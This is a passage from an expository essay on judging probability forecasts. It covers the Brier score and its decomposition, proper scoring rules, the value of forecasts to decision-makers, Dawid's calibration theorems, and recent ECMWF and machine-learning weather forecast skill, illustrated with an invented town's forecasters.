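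*Skill* is improvement over a reference forecast, usually the climatological one. The climatological forecast has no skill in this sense, but that doesn't make it mistaken. The same is true of a forecast that gives every ten-digit number a 4.5 percent chance of being prime.

### The Brier score

To measure skill, weather services still use a score that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Let *x* be the forecast probability of rain on a given day, and let *y* be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty for that day is (*x* − *y*)², and the *Brier score* is the average penalty over all days. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

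A forecast of 30 percent costs 0.7², or 0.49, on a wet day and 0.3², or 0.09, on a dry one. The climatological forecaster's score is therefore

(300 × 0.49 + 700 × 0.09)/1,000 = 0.21.

Allan Murphy showed in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) that the Brier score is made up of three parts. To see how, take all the days on which a forecaster said *x*, and let *f* be the share of them that were wet. The average penalty on those days is

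*f*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *f*)*x*² = (*x* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*).

Now average this over the whole record. If *b* is the overall frequency of rain, the average of *f*(1 − *f*) equals *b*(1 − *b*) minus the average of (*f* − *b*)², so

Brier score = average of (*x* − *f*)² − average of (*f* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

Meteorologists call these terms *reliability*, *resolution* and *uncertainty*. Reliability is the same as Foster and Hart's calibration score. Despite its name, it measures error, so 0 is best. Resolution measures how much the frequency of rain differs between the groups of days that the forecaster separates, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the weather. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* points out that it is the score of someone who always states the overall frequency.

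The table gives these terms for the town's four forecasters and for the newcomer who mistakes low readings for high ones. The last column is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the climatological score.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatological | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0% |
| Wind | 0 | 0.0324 | 0.21 | 0.1776 | 15% |
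| Barometer | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 19% |
| Two-instrument | 0 | 0.0868 | 0.21 | 0.1232 | 41% |
| Newcomer | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.33 | −57% |

The four forecasters all have a reliability error of zero, so they differ only in resolution, which they gain from their instruments. Jochen Bröcker proved more generally in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that better information, suitably defined, improves the resolution term.

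The newcomer has the same resolution as the barometer forecaster but does worse than someone with no instruments. A listener who has kept the newcomer's record can correct the forecasts by treating 10 percent as 50 and 50 percent as 10, which lowers the score from 0.33 to 0.17. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses such corrections to define reliability and resolution. Reliability is the improvement from relabelling the forecasts, here 0.33 − 0.17 = 0.16. Resolution is the amount by which the relabelled forecasts beat climatology, here 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04. Nobody could improve the climatological forecasts this way, because they are the same on wet and dry days. Zhu and Ebert note in their guidance on ensemble forecasts that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but can't create resolution.

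The uncertainty term makes it misleading to compare raw scores from different climates. In a desert where it rains on one day in 100, a forecaster who says 1 percent every day scores 0.0099, far better than the two-instrument forecaster in the town. The skill column removes this advantage, since the desert forecaster's skill is zero. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, cites forecasts of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as high in quality but of little value.

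A skill score of 41 percent means that the two-instrument forecaster has closed 41 percent of the gap between climatology and perfect foresight. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* argues that perfect foresight is often an unattainable benchmark, because nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly. If the town's barometer and wind vane capture everything anyone could learn about tomorrow's rain, 41 percent is the best possible score.

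Small records can also distort Murphy's three terms. Suppose a forecaster gives a slightly different number every day, such as 31.2 percent and then 31.3. Each group of days with the same forecast then contains only one day, so its frequency of rain is 0 or 1. The forecaster would appear to have perfect resolution and very poor reliability, regardless of the forecasts' quality. Grouping similar forecasts, as Dawid does when he checks calibration, avoids this but discards some detail.

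### Why it pays to state your real probability

A forecaster who knows about the Brier score might try to improve it by announcing something other than what they believe. Suppose the forecaster's personal probability of rain is *p* but they announce *x*. By their own lights, the penalty to expect is

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)².

The algebra is the same as before, with a personal probability in place of a frequency. The forecaster's choice of *x* doesn't affect *p*(1 − *p*). The other term, (*x* − *p*)², is smallest when *x* = *p*, so reporting *p* honestly gives the best expected score. Someone who believes the chance is 30 percent but reports 50 percent expects an extra penalty of 0.2², or 0.04.

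Statisticians call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if stating one's real probability is the only way to get the best expected score. Some natural rules fail this test, such as one that penalizes the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square. Under that rule, a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 30 percent and says so expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while saying 0 percent gives an expected penalty of 0.3. The town's climatological forecaster should therefore announce every evening that it certainly won't rain, and a listener couldn't tell a 30 percent opinion from a 5 percent one.

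Like the Brier score, the *logarithmic score*, which the British statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is strictly proper. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives a 0 percent chance of rain on a wet day gets an infinite penalty, compared with 1 under the Brier score. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that every strictly proper score, including the Brier score, splits into one part for calibration and another for what they call refinement.

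The argument for honesty uses only the forecaster's own probabilities, so it doesn't require a physical chance of rain, and de Finetti himself recommended the quadratic rule. The argument does assume that the forecaster wants the best expected score, and DeGroot and Fienberg see little reason to believe this of forecasters in general. If listeners complain more about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine, a broadcaster has a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

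### What a forecast is worth to a trader

A Brier score doesn't measure how much money or trouble a forecast will save. Suppose rain would ruin $100 worth of goods at a trader's stall in the town. Each evening the trader can pay $25 for a cover that prevents the whole loss. If the probability of rain is *x*, the expected loss without the cover is $100 × *x*. The trader should pay for the cover whenever the probability is above 25 percent, which is the cost of the cover divided by the loss it prevents.

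| Forecasts the trader follows | Days with the cover | Wet days without it | Average daily cost | Share of the $100 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatological | 1,000 | 0 | $25.00 | 0.25 |
| Wind | 500 | 60 | $18.50 | 0.185 |
| Barometer | 500 | 50 | $17.50 | 0.175 |
| Two-instrument | 250 | 100 | $16.25 | 0.1625 |
| Perfect foresight | 300 | 0 | $7.50 | 0.075 |

Even the climatological forecast is useful to a trader who doesn't know the climate. A trader who never used the cover would lose $30 a day on average, so the advice to use it every day saves $5 a day. But once the trader knows that it rains on 30 percent of days, the climatological forecaster adds nothing and is, in DeGroot and Fienberg's words, "clearly useless."

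With the two-instrument forecasts, the trader loses goods to rain on 100 days, twice as many as with the barometer forecasts, but still has lower total costs. The savings come from the 250 days that follow a low barometer and an east wind. The barometer forecaster says 50 percent for each of these days, so the trader spends $6,250 on covers. The two-instrument forecaster says 20 percent, so the trader spends nothing on covers and loses $5,000 on the 50 wet days.

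The benefit depends on the user's costs. If the cover cost $60, a trader would use it only when the probability of rain was above 60 percent. The climatological, wind and barometer forecasters never give a probability that high, so a trader relying on any of them would pay an average of $30 a day. The two-instrument forecaster says 80 percent on 250 days, which would bring the average down to $25. If the cover cost $90, a trader following any of the four would never use it.

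### When the expected total is the actual total

The trader decides each evening by comparing expected costs, but the actual cost depends on whether it rains the next day. Höltgen asks when such decisions lead to the results expected from the forecasts. He assigns each outcome a *utility*, a number for how much a person values it. In his example, someone who carries an umbrella gets 0 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, because carrying it was a nuisance. Without an umbrella, they get −3 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the probability of rain is *p*, the expected utility is *p* − 1 with the umbrella and −3*p* without it, so carrying one is better when *p* is above 25 percent.

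Höltgen proves that a person's actual total over a series of days equals the predicted total if the forecasts are calibrated on every set of days with the same stakes. In symbols, if *u*ᵢ(1) and *u*ᵢ(0) are the utilities of rain and dry weather on day *i*, then

Σ [*y*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(1) + (1 − *y*ᵢ)*u*ᵢ(0)] = Σ [*p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(1) + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*u*ᵢ(0)].

The proof groups outcomes that have the same utility. If the forecast probabilities in each group add up to the actual number of wet days, they correctly predict how many times the person will receive each utility, and therefore the total utility.

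The umbrella decision divides days into two groups, those with an umbrella and those without. A forecaster who is calibrated in the ordinary sense, separately for each stated probability, is also calibrated on both groups, wherever the person sets the threshold. The person can therefore use the forecasts to compare thresholds in advance, and the threshold with the best predicted total will also have the best actual total. Höltgen observes that this makes probabilities useful even in a deterministic world without physical chances.

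In the town, a person who follows the barometer forecaster carries an umbrella on 500 days and expects a total of −250 from those days and −150 from the rest. It stays dry on 250 of the umbrella days and rains on 50 of the others, so the actual total is −400, as predicted. A person who follows the climatological forecaster carries an umbrella every day and expects −700, which is also the actual total. Both people get the totals they expected, but the one who follows the barometer forecaster loses 300 less. Höltgen likewise says that calibration can't be the only standard for forecasts.

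His condition can easily fail. Suppose a fish seller relies on the barometer forecaster and sets up a stall only on days after a west wind, when the boats can land. On the 250 of those days that also follow a high barometer, the forecast is 10 percent, so the fish seller leaves the stall uncovered and expects rain on 25 of them, but it rains on 40. The barometer forecaster is calibrated over all days but not over the days when the fish seller has something at stake. Höltgen notes that the calibration requirement becomes very strong as the stakes vary more. Forecasts could be used to compare every possible pattern of carrying and not carrying an umbrella only if they were all 0 or 100 percent and always right.

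### When one forecaster is better for everyone

The stall trader prefers the barometer forecaster to the wind forecaster, but might someone with different costs prefer the wind forecaster? DeGroot and Fienberg answer questions like this with a theory that the American statistician David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s for comparing experiments. In this theory, one source of information is at least as good as another for every purpose if we can imitate the second by adding random noise to the first.

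Take someone who hears only the barometer forecasts and has a 20-sided die. When the barometer forecaster says 50 percent, this person rolls the die and announces 12 percent if it lands on 1 and 48 percent otherwise. When the barometer forecaster says 10 percent, the person announces 48 percent on a 1 and 12 percent otherwise. The frequency of rain on the days given 48 percent will then be, on average,

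0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 10% = 48%,

and on the days given 12 percent it will be 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 50% = 12%. The imitator announces each number on about half of all days, just as the wind forecaster does. From the record of forecasts and outcomes, nobody could tell the two apart.

The wind forecasts therefore can't be more useful to anyone than the barometer forecasts. A user with the barometer forecasts could roll the die and do just as well as with the wind forecasts. But the die carries no information about tomorrow's weather, so the user gains nothing by rolling it.

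DeGroot and Fienberg define *refinement* in this way. Let *v*(*x*) be the share of days on which calibrated forecaster A says *x*, and *w*(*y*) the share on which calibrated forecaster B says *y*. Forecaster A is at least as refined as B if there are probabilities *h*(*y* | *x*) for turning A's numbers into B's such that, for every *y*,

Σ *h*(*y* | *x*) *v*(*x*) = *w*(*y*) and Σ *h*(*y* | *x*) *x* *v*(*x*) = *y* *w*(*y*),

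where the sums cover every number *x* that A uses. The first equation gives the imitation the right mix of forecasts, and the second keeps it calibrated. Roughly speaking, the more refined forecaster spreads the forecasts further towards 0 and 100 percent while staying calibrated. The always correct forecaster is the most refined of all, and the climatological forecaster is the least. In the town, the order from most to least refined is two-instrument, barometer, wind and climatological.

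Calibration is essential here because anyone can give extreme probabilities. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from an international working group, distinguishes *sharpness*, the tendency to give extreme forecasts, from *resolution*, which also depends on what happens afterwards. Someone who tossed a coin each evening to decide whether to forecast a 0 or 100 percent chance of rain would be as sharp as possible but have no resolution. For calibrated forecasters, the stated probabilities equal the frequencies of the events forecast, so a sharper forecaster also has more resolution.

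### Two forecasters that nobody can rank

Some pairs of calibrated forecasters cannot be ordered this way. Suppose a fifth forecaster in the town measures only humidity. On 250 of the 1,000 evenings, the air is so dry that rain never follows, and this forecaster says 0 percent. On the other 750 evenings, the forecaster says 40 percent, and it rains on 300 of the following days. The humidity forecaster is perfectly calibrated, like the barometer forecaster.

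Three traders each stand to lose $100 in the rain, but pay different prices for a cover.

| Price of the cover | Average daily cost with the barometer forecasts | Average daily cost with the humidity forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5.00 | $3.75 |
| $25 | $17.50 | $18.75 |
| $45 | $27.50 | $30.00 |

A trader with a $5 cover uses it even at a 10 percent chance of rain, so the barometer forecasts never change what this trader does. The humidity forecasts help this trader by identifying 250 days when the cover is unnecessary. A trader with a $45 cover needs to find the days when rain is most likely, and the humidity forecasts are never high enough to justify using it. The two forecasters are equally useful to a trader whose cover costs exactly $20.

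Even strictly proper scores can rank these two forecasters differently. The barometer forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.17 against 0.18, but the humidity forecaster has the better logarithmic score, 0.505 against 0.509 using natural logarithms. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that this can't happen when one calibrated forecaster is more refined than another, because every strictly proper score then ranks the more refined one higher.

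A single score can rank any two forecasters only because it fixes in advance the weight given to different users. The Brier score gives equal weight to every price of cover. If many traders each have $1 at stake, and the prices of their covers are spread evenly from nothing to $1, the score is exactly twice their average extra cost from following the forecaster instead of having perfect foresight. The logarithmic score gives more weight to people with very cheap or very expensive protection, which is why it favours the forecaster who can rule rain out. Both scores are valid, but a trader who knows the price of her cover should compare the costs of following each forecaster directly.

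Refinement compares two forecasters as alternatives, but someone who already has the barometer forecasts can still benefit from the wind reading, since the forecaster who uses both instruments does better than the one who uses only the barometer.

### How much skill do real forecasts have?

Real forecasters gain skill from knowing the present state of the atmosphere, which helps less the further ahead they forecast. ECMWF tracks this decline for rainfall amounts with the *continuous ranked probability score*, which is related to the Brier score. It adds up the Brier scores for forecasts of more than 1 millimetre of rain, more than 2 millimetres, and so on across all possible amounts. As with the Brier score, ECMWF converts the result to a percentage scale on which climatology scores 0% and a perfect forecast scores 100%.

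Haiden and colleagues compare five forecasting centres for the year to July 2025. Skill at forecasting 24-hour rainfall stays below roughly 30 percent even for the next day, and ECMWF's falls below 10 percent about seven days ahead. Skill at forecasting temperature near the ground lies between roughly 15 and 50 percent over the first week. These figures cover the whole region outside the tropics. They come from comparing forecasts for a square of the map with a measurement at one station inside it, so a shower that misses the rain gauge counts against a forecaster who correctly expected it nearby.

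Beyond that, a well-calibrated forecast for a given day gets closer and closer to the climatological one. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) explains that most of the information in the atmosphere's starting state is gone after about two weeks. The slow influence of the oceans and the land is still weak then. The remaining skill comes mainly from a few large patterns, such as a band of tropical storms that travels eastward around the globe, and it applies to averages over a week or more rather than to rain on a particular afternoon.

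On 29 November, ECMWF's experimental long-range system predicted temperatures about 1 °C above normal for most of Europe in Christmas week 2026, with somewhat wetter weather than usual in many places. ECMWF describes this as a shift in the odds relative to climatology, not a precise forecast.

At these ranges, measured skill depends heavily on the reference forecast. ECMWF also compares its forecasts for three and four weeks ahead with *persistence*, which here assumes that the weather forecast for the second week will continue. In recent winters its forecasts of unusually cold spells have beaten persistence by a large margin. Haiden and colleagues attribute this to persistence doing badly, apparently because the northern hemisphere had no long-lasting blocked weather patterns in those winters. A forecast's measured skill can therefore rise because the reference got worse. ECMWF's advisory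 committee, in an assessment included in Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*, found no statistically significant rise in skill at predicting warm summer and cold winter spells three and four weeks ahead.

### Forecasts from machine learning

The largest recent gains have come from models that learn from records of past weather instead of solving the equations for how air moves. Google DeepMind introduced one such model, GenCast, in December 2024, and its forecasts were about as skillful as ECMWF's physics-based ones. ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS ENS, as a regular service on 1 July 2025.

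Like the older system, AIFS ENS produces many forecasts, 51 at a time. The older system varies the starting conditions and its representation of physical processes. AIFS ENS also adds random noise inside the model, as ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* explains, so each run is a different draw from the range of outcomes the model has learned.

Haiden and Chevallier report that ECMWF's machine-learning forecasts typically have errors 5 to 15 percent smaller than its physics-based ones in the medium range (up to about 15 days). For rainfall the improvement is about 10 percent, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning at the same accuracy. The November 2024 upgrade of the physics-based system improved rainfall forecasts by only 0.5 to 1 percent, even though it was the system's largest single-upgrade improvement in over a decade for conditions higher in the atmosphere.

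The new system isn't better in every respect. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, it predicts the paths of tropical cyclones much better but tends to underestimate their strength, and its grid squares are about 31 kilometres across, compared with 9 for the physics-based system. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists runs that differ too much from each other, and physically impossible features that can appear over high ground in forecasts more than ten days ahead. ECMWF released a second version on 12 May 2026, as scheduled.

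Machine learning has done less to extend the outer limit of forecasting. AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF's experimental system for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, matches the skill of the physics-based system from the second week to the sixth but doesn't generally exceed it. However, it predicts part of the travelling band of tropical storms about eight days further ahead than the physics-based system does. Such patterns occur only a few times a year, so one year of forecasts is too short a test. ECMWF therefore left 2007 to 2011 out of the model's training data and tested it on those five years.

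## Can the record of outcomes show that a forecaster was wrong?

In May 2011, after American troops killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, President Barack Obama said in an interview that it had been "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden would be there. Dawid cites this as an example of risk in public life. Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't show that 55 percent was the right number. An adviser who had said 95 or 30 percent could accept the same outcome without contradiction.

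A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent. A forecaster who says 70 percent for rain allows a 30 percent chance that the day will be dry. But Foster and Hart (2021) observe in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* that such a forecaster can be proven wrong over time, if they say 70 percent on many days and the frequency of rain on those days is far from 70 percent.

A long record of outcomes can give strong evidence that a forecaster was wrong, but not proof, because even a terrible record can happen by bad luck. Suppose a forecaster keeps saying 30 percent, and it rains on half of those days. Ten days are too few to tell us much, since even if 30 percent was correct, five or more of them would be wet about 15 percent of the time. Over 500 days, if 30 percent was correct each day whatever had happened before, the probability of 250 or more wet days is less than one in a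 billion billion. Most people would conclude that something was wrong with the forecasts.

An improbable record is not enough to show that a forecaster was wrong. If a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of rain on each of ten days, every possible sequence of wet and dry days has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the record will be improbable whatever happens. An improbable record clearly counts against a forecaster if we decided beforehand what kind of record would count. Dawid compares this to a statistical significance test.

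Some records leave little doubt that the forecasters were wrong. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's summary of long-range predictions that pundits made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave probabilities of 65 percent to rosy scenarios that happened 15 percent of the time. Pessimists gave 70 percent to bleak ones that happened 12 percent of the time. These forecasts were not independent, since one worldwide boom or slump could decide many of them at once, but the gaps between the stated probabilities and the outcomes are very large.

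### Why coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated

Forecasters can also have opinions about how their own records will turn out. In 1982 Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run.

His theorem is about someone who gives a probability of rain each evening after seeing everything that has happened so far, including the outcomes of earlier forecasts. All of these probabilities come from a single coherent set of opinions by conditioning. A tester then picks out days to check, using any rule that depends only on what the forecaster knows the evening before. The rule might pick every day, or every day with a forecast close to 30 percent. Among the days picked so far, let *f* be the share that were wet and *m* the average forecast. If the rule goes on picking days forever, then by the forecaster's own probabilities,

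P(*f* − *m* approaches 0) = 1.

The rule must not depend on the outcome of the day it picks. Otherwise a tester could pick only dry days and make any forecaster look bad.

The statistician John Pratt noticed a simpler case in 1962. Each evening, a forecaster names a temperature that, in the forecaster's view, the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. To the forecaster, whether the maximum is above that figure is like the toss of a fair coin, independent of earlier tosses because each figure already takes account of all the earlier results. If 80 percent of the maximums over several years are above the forecaster's figures, something has happened that the forecaster considered practically impossible.

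The proof for rain uses the same idea. Let the error on a picked day be *y* − *x*, where *x* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. In the evening, the forecaster expects this error to be zero on average, because *x* is their probability of rain. The running total of errors therefore behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Past errors don't help to predict the next one, so the variances of the errors add up. Each is at most 1/4, so after *n* picked days the standard deviation of the average error is at most

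√(*n*/4)/*n* = 1/(2√*n*).

That is 5 percentage points after 100 days and half a point after 10,000. To show that the average error actually settles at zero, Dawid divides the error on the *n*th picked day by *n* and adds up the results. However long the record, the variance of this sum is at most

1/4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41.

A fair game whose variance stays below a fixed limit converges to some final value with probability 1, so the average error goes to zero.

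### Too sure of themselves

Dawid called the theorem's implications for the theory of coherence "destructive". A forecaster might arrive in the invented town convinced that every day has a 10 percent chance of rain, whatever happened on other days. After 1,000 days, 300 of them wet, this forecaster can coherently still say 10 percent and still be certain that the frequency will eventually fall to 10 percent.

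Few sensible people are so sure of themselves. The British statistician Dennis Lindley used the name "Cromwell's rule" for the principle that we should not give a probability of zero to anything that could happen. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Dawid allows exceptions for events that we can safely ignore, such as a dart hitting one exactly specified point on a board. We can't safely ignore bad calibration, because it often happens to real forecasters.

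Dawid argues that a coherent forecaster can't adjust a forecast to match their past record. Suppose it has rained on half of the days that a forecaster gave a 10 percent chance of rain. The forecaster already knew this when arriving at 10 percent for this evening, so changing it to 50 would mean having two probabilities for the same event on the same information. Ana also learns from the record when she raises her probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.8, but she isn't overriding a probability she has just worked out, because her original opinions already determined how she would respond to each wet or dry day.

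Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own opinions like a computer program that produces probabilities, relying on them while their record is good and repairing or replacing them when it isn't. He accepted that this would be incoherent, and that an incoherent forecaster wouldn't necessarily do any better.

In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the American statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but thought it a minor problem, since coherent beliefs needn't fit the facts. Kadane also pointed out that the theorem assumes a forecaster who foresees every observation and every new meteorological theory that might matter, decides in advance how to respond to each, and never forgets anything. Nobody can do this. Real forecasters have only a rough version of such opinions, so they can take a bad record as a sign that they made a mistake in working out their opinions, and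 correct it as they would an error in arithmetic. This seems a good defence of real people who try to be coherent, but it doesn't help the stubborn forecaster, who has made no such mistake.

Teddy Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, criticised calibration. All coherent forecasters are sure that they will be calibrated in the long run, so this expectation gives nobody a reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. In the short run, Seidenfeld argued, calibration is worse than useless as a target because it rewards forecasters for ignoring what they know.

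The town's two-instrument forecaster can illustrate this. Suppose a tester will calculate the forecaster's calibration score over four days, one for each combination of barometer and wind. The honest forecasts are 80, 20, 16 and 4 percent. Each is used only once, so the frequency of rain for each will be 0 or 1, and the expected score is

(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.84 + 0.04 × 0.96)/4 = 0.1232.

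If the forecaster says 30 percent on all four days, the tester compares 30 percent with the frequency over the whole group, and the expected score falls to 0.0308, a quarter of what it was. A lower score is better, so the forecaster does best by hiding what the instruments show. The Brier score is strictly proper, so it doesn't have this fault.

### Four tests

Listeners don't have to share a forecaster's confidence, and in 2018 Dawid put his theorem to a more constructive use. If forecasters are certain that they will pass a test and then fail it, their forecasts are discredited by their own standards. Nobody has to know the "true" probability of rain to apply such a test. Dawid describes four, each of which compares the average forecast on some set of days with the frequency of rain on those days:

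- *Overall calibration* uses all the days together.
- *Probability calibration* uses the days on which the forecaster gave the same number. This is calibration in the ordinary sense.
- *Subset calibration* uses any set of days that the tester picks without looking at the weather or at the forecaster's information, such as every second day.
- *Information-based calibration* uses any set of days that the forecaster's own information can pick out, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

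When wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50 percent passes the first two tests. But on odd-numbered days the average forecast is 50 percent and it always rains, so the forecaster fails the subset test.

Checking odd and even days separately isn't always enough. In an example from Foster and Vohra, two dry days are followed by two wet ones, over and over. It rains on half of the odd-numbered days and half of the even-numbered ones, so a constant forecast of 50 percent matches the frequency of rain on both. But a tester who looks at the previous two days would find that it always rains after two dry ones. If wet days tend to come in spells, Ana's formula fails in the same way on days that follow a wet day.

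The next table applies the tests to forecasters in the invented town, assuming that the instrument readings follow no pattern in the calendar.

| Forecaster | All days | Days with the same forecast | Every second day | Days the forecaster's information can pick out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 40% every day | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Newcomer who misreads the barometer | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
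| Reads the barometer but says 30% every day | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Climatological | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Barometer | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Wind | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Two-instrument | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The newcomer passes the test on every second day because forecasts of 10 and 50 percent still average 30 percent on those days. The information-based test includes all the others, because forecasters know the date and what they have just forecast. Forecasts must pass this test to be valid relative to an information base.

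The climatological forecaster would fail a test on the 500 days that follow a low barometer. The forecast was 30 percent on all of them, but it rained on 50 percent, a gap of nearly ten standard deviations. However, a tester needs a barometer to pick out those days, and the climatological forecaster doesn't have one. Dawid insists that a fair tester use only the forecaster's information. The failure shows that someone with a barometer could have made a better forecast, not that the climatological forecaster misused what they knew.

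Better informed forecasters have the same problem. On the 250 days that follow a low barometer and a west wind, the barometer forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of rain, but it rains on 80 percent of them. The two-instrument forecaster, who never gives less than a 4 percent chance, would fail on the 250 days that follow very dry air, when it never rains. If testers could use any information, the only forecasters who would pass are those who gave 100 percent before every rainy day and 0 percent before every dry day.

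The same distinction matters outside meteorology. Psychologists use a questionnaire called the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide to sort offenders into nine categories. If an assessor knows only an offender's category, the only valid forecast is the reoffending rate for that category. A prison officer who knows the offender well might have good reason to give a different number, but that wouldn't make the assessor's forecast invalid relative to the category.

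### With the same information, only one answer

The information-based test is very strict. Dawid proved that if two sets of forecasts are both valid relative to the same information base, the difference between them must shrink to zero as the record grows.

To see why, suppose that Ana and Ben have the same information, and consider the days on which Ana's forecast is at least 5 points higher than Ben's. Both forecasts depend only on the shared information, so that information is enough to pick out these days. If there were infinitely many of them, Ana's average forecast on these days would have to match the frequency of rain in the long run, and so would Ben's. But their averages differ by at least 5 points, so they can't both match it. There can therefore be only a finite number of such days, and the same argument works for a gap of any other size, in either direction.

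This uses frequencies to do something Jaynes wanted to do by finding the correct starting opinion. De Finetti was right that Ana and Ben can reasonably disagree after ten days. But if both give valid forecasts relative to the records they share, they can't go on disagreeing by a fixed amount. The stubborn forecaster can disagree with them forever, but only by giving invalid forecasts.

Dawid (1985) argues in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that we can treat the values on which valid forecasts agree as the correct objective probabilities for a sequence of outcomes. But those values depend on how much information the forecasters use.

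The proof fails when the forecasters have different information. On every evening with a low barometer, the barometer forecaster says 50 percent and the climatological forecaster says 30, so the gap never shrinks. Picking out these evenings requires a barometer. The climatological forecasts aren't valid relative to the barometer readings, because they are too low after a low reading. The barometer forecasts aren't valid relative to the climatological forecaster's information, because it doesn't include those readings. The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires both sets of forecasts to be valid relative to the same information base.

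Both can therefore be valid, each relative to what its forecaster knew. The forecasts of 70 and 90 percent can also both be valid if the forecasters know different things. If they always have the same information and disagree by 20 points on infinitely many days, at least one of them is giving invalid forecasts.

Dawid points out that the theorem doesn't fix the probability of rain on any particular day, because changing any finite number of forecasts makes no difference in the long run. He adds that the theorem requires the cases to come in a single sequence. Days have a natural order, but the results of students who each take and retake several exams don't, and different ways of ordering them could lead to conflicting requirements.

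In practice, forecasts that use more information are also harder to make valid relative to that information, because fewer cases match, as with Sam's risk of death. Dawid imagines assessing the risk that a prisoner called Cain will be violent if released. An assessor who uses only a few simple characteristics can check the estimated risk against many similar prisoners, but gives up the chance of a sharper forecast. Dawid thinks this trade-off may be worthwhile in court, and suggests that a law could specify which characteristics to use.

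### Weather that defeats any method

The uniqueness theorem doesn't show how to find valid forecasts, or that any exist. In 1982 Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some coherent set of opinions would be calibrated whatever the weather turned out to be. In 1985 Oakes showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that this was impossible.

Oakes imagines weather that depends on the forecast. When the forecaster says *x*, the chance of rain is *x* + 1/2 if *x* is at most 1/2, and 1 − *x* if *x* is greater than 1/2. In the long run, it rains on 80 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and on 20 percent of the days with an 80 percent forecast. The chance of rain never equals the forecast, so every forecast that the forecaster keeps using is miscalibrated.

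In a simpler version, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. Ana starts at 50 percent and adds each real day to her two imaginary ones, so she sees the following weather.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's forecast | 50% | 33% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 43% |
| Weather | Dry | Rain | Dry | Rain | Dry | Rain |

It never rains when Ana says 50 percent, and always rains when she says less. Her forecasts depend only on past weather, so this can happen without anybody listening to them, as long as wet and dry days alternate. A forecaster who looked for alternating weather would do very well here, but would do badly on some other sequence.

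Belot proves in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that, in one mathematical sense, a forecasting method typically fails to become calibrated. His proof uses a game in which two players take turns adding days to the weather record, as many as they like on each turn. The first player wants the method to be calibrated in the long run, and the second wants to prevent it. On each turn, the second player adds a wet day whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and a dry day whenever it isn't, until the average error on either the high forecasts or the low ones is at least 25 points. The second player can do this again on every later turn, whatever the first player does, so the errors never settle at zero. This means that the sequences on which the method succeeds form a negligible set in the topological sense.

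Dawid had earlier replied to a similar result that such sequences must be rare in some sense, because any coherent, computable forecaster gives them a total probability of zero. Belot finds this troubling because coherent forecasters are certain they will succeed at a task they typically fail, in the topological sense of "typically". He doubts that rationality could require such confidence.

But "typical" in this sense has little to do with what we should expect. By the same standard, the share of heads in an endless series of coin tosses typically never settles down, yet few people would therefore stop expecting about half of a thousand tosses to land heads. Belot himself sees no special problem for practical statisticians. His result does show that confidence in being calibrated has to come from assumptions about the weather, not from logic alone.

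### Passing without knowing any meteorology

Forecasters can avoid the problem Oakes identified by choosing their forecasts at random. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which Nature wins if the forecaster can't randomise. If the forecaster can, some methods are almost certain to be well calibrated in the ordinary sense, whatever the weather. This holds even if the weather depends on all the earlier forecasts and on the probabilities the forecaster will use to draw the next one, as long as it doesn't depend on the number actually drawn.

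In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) gives a short proof that he first found in 1995. He imagines a "rainmaker" who decides the weather each day, perhaps also by rolling dice.

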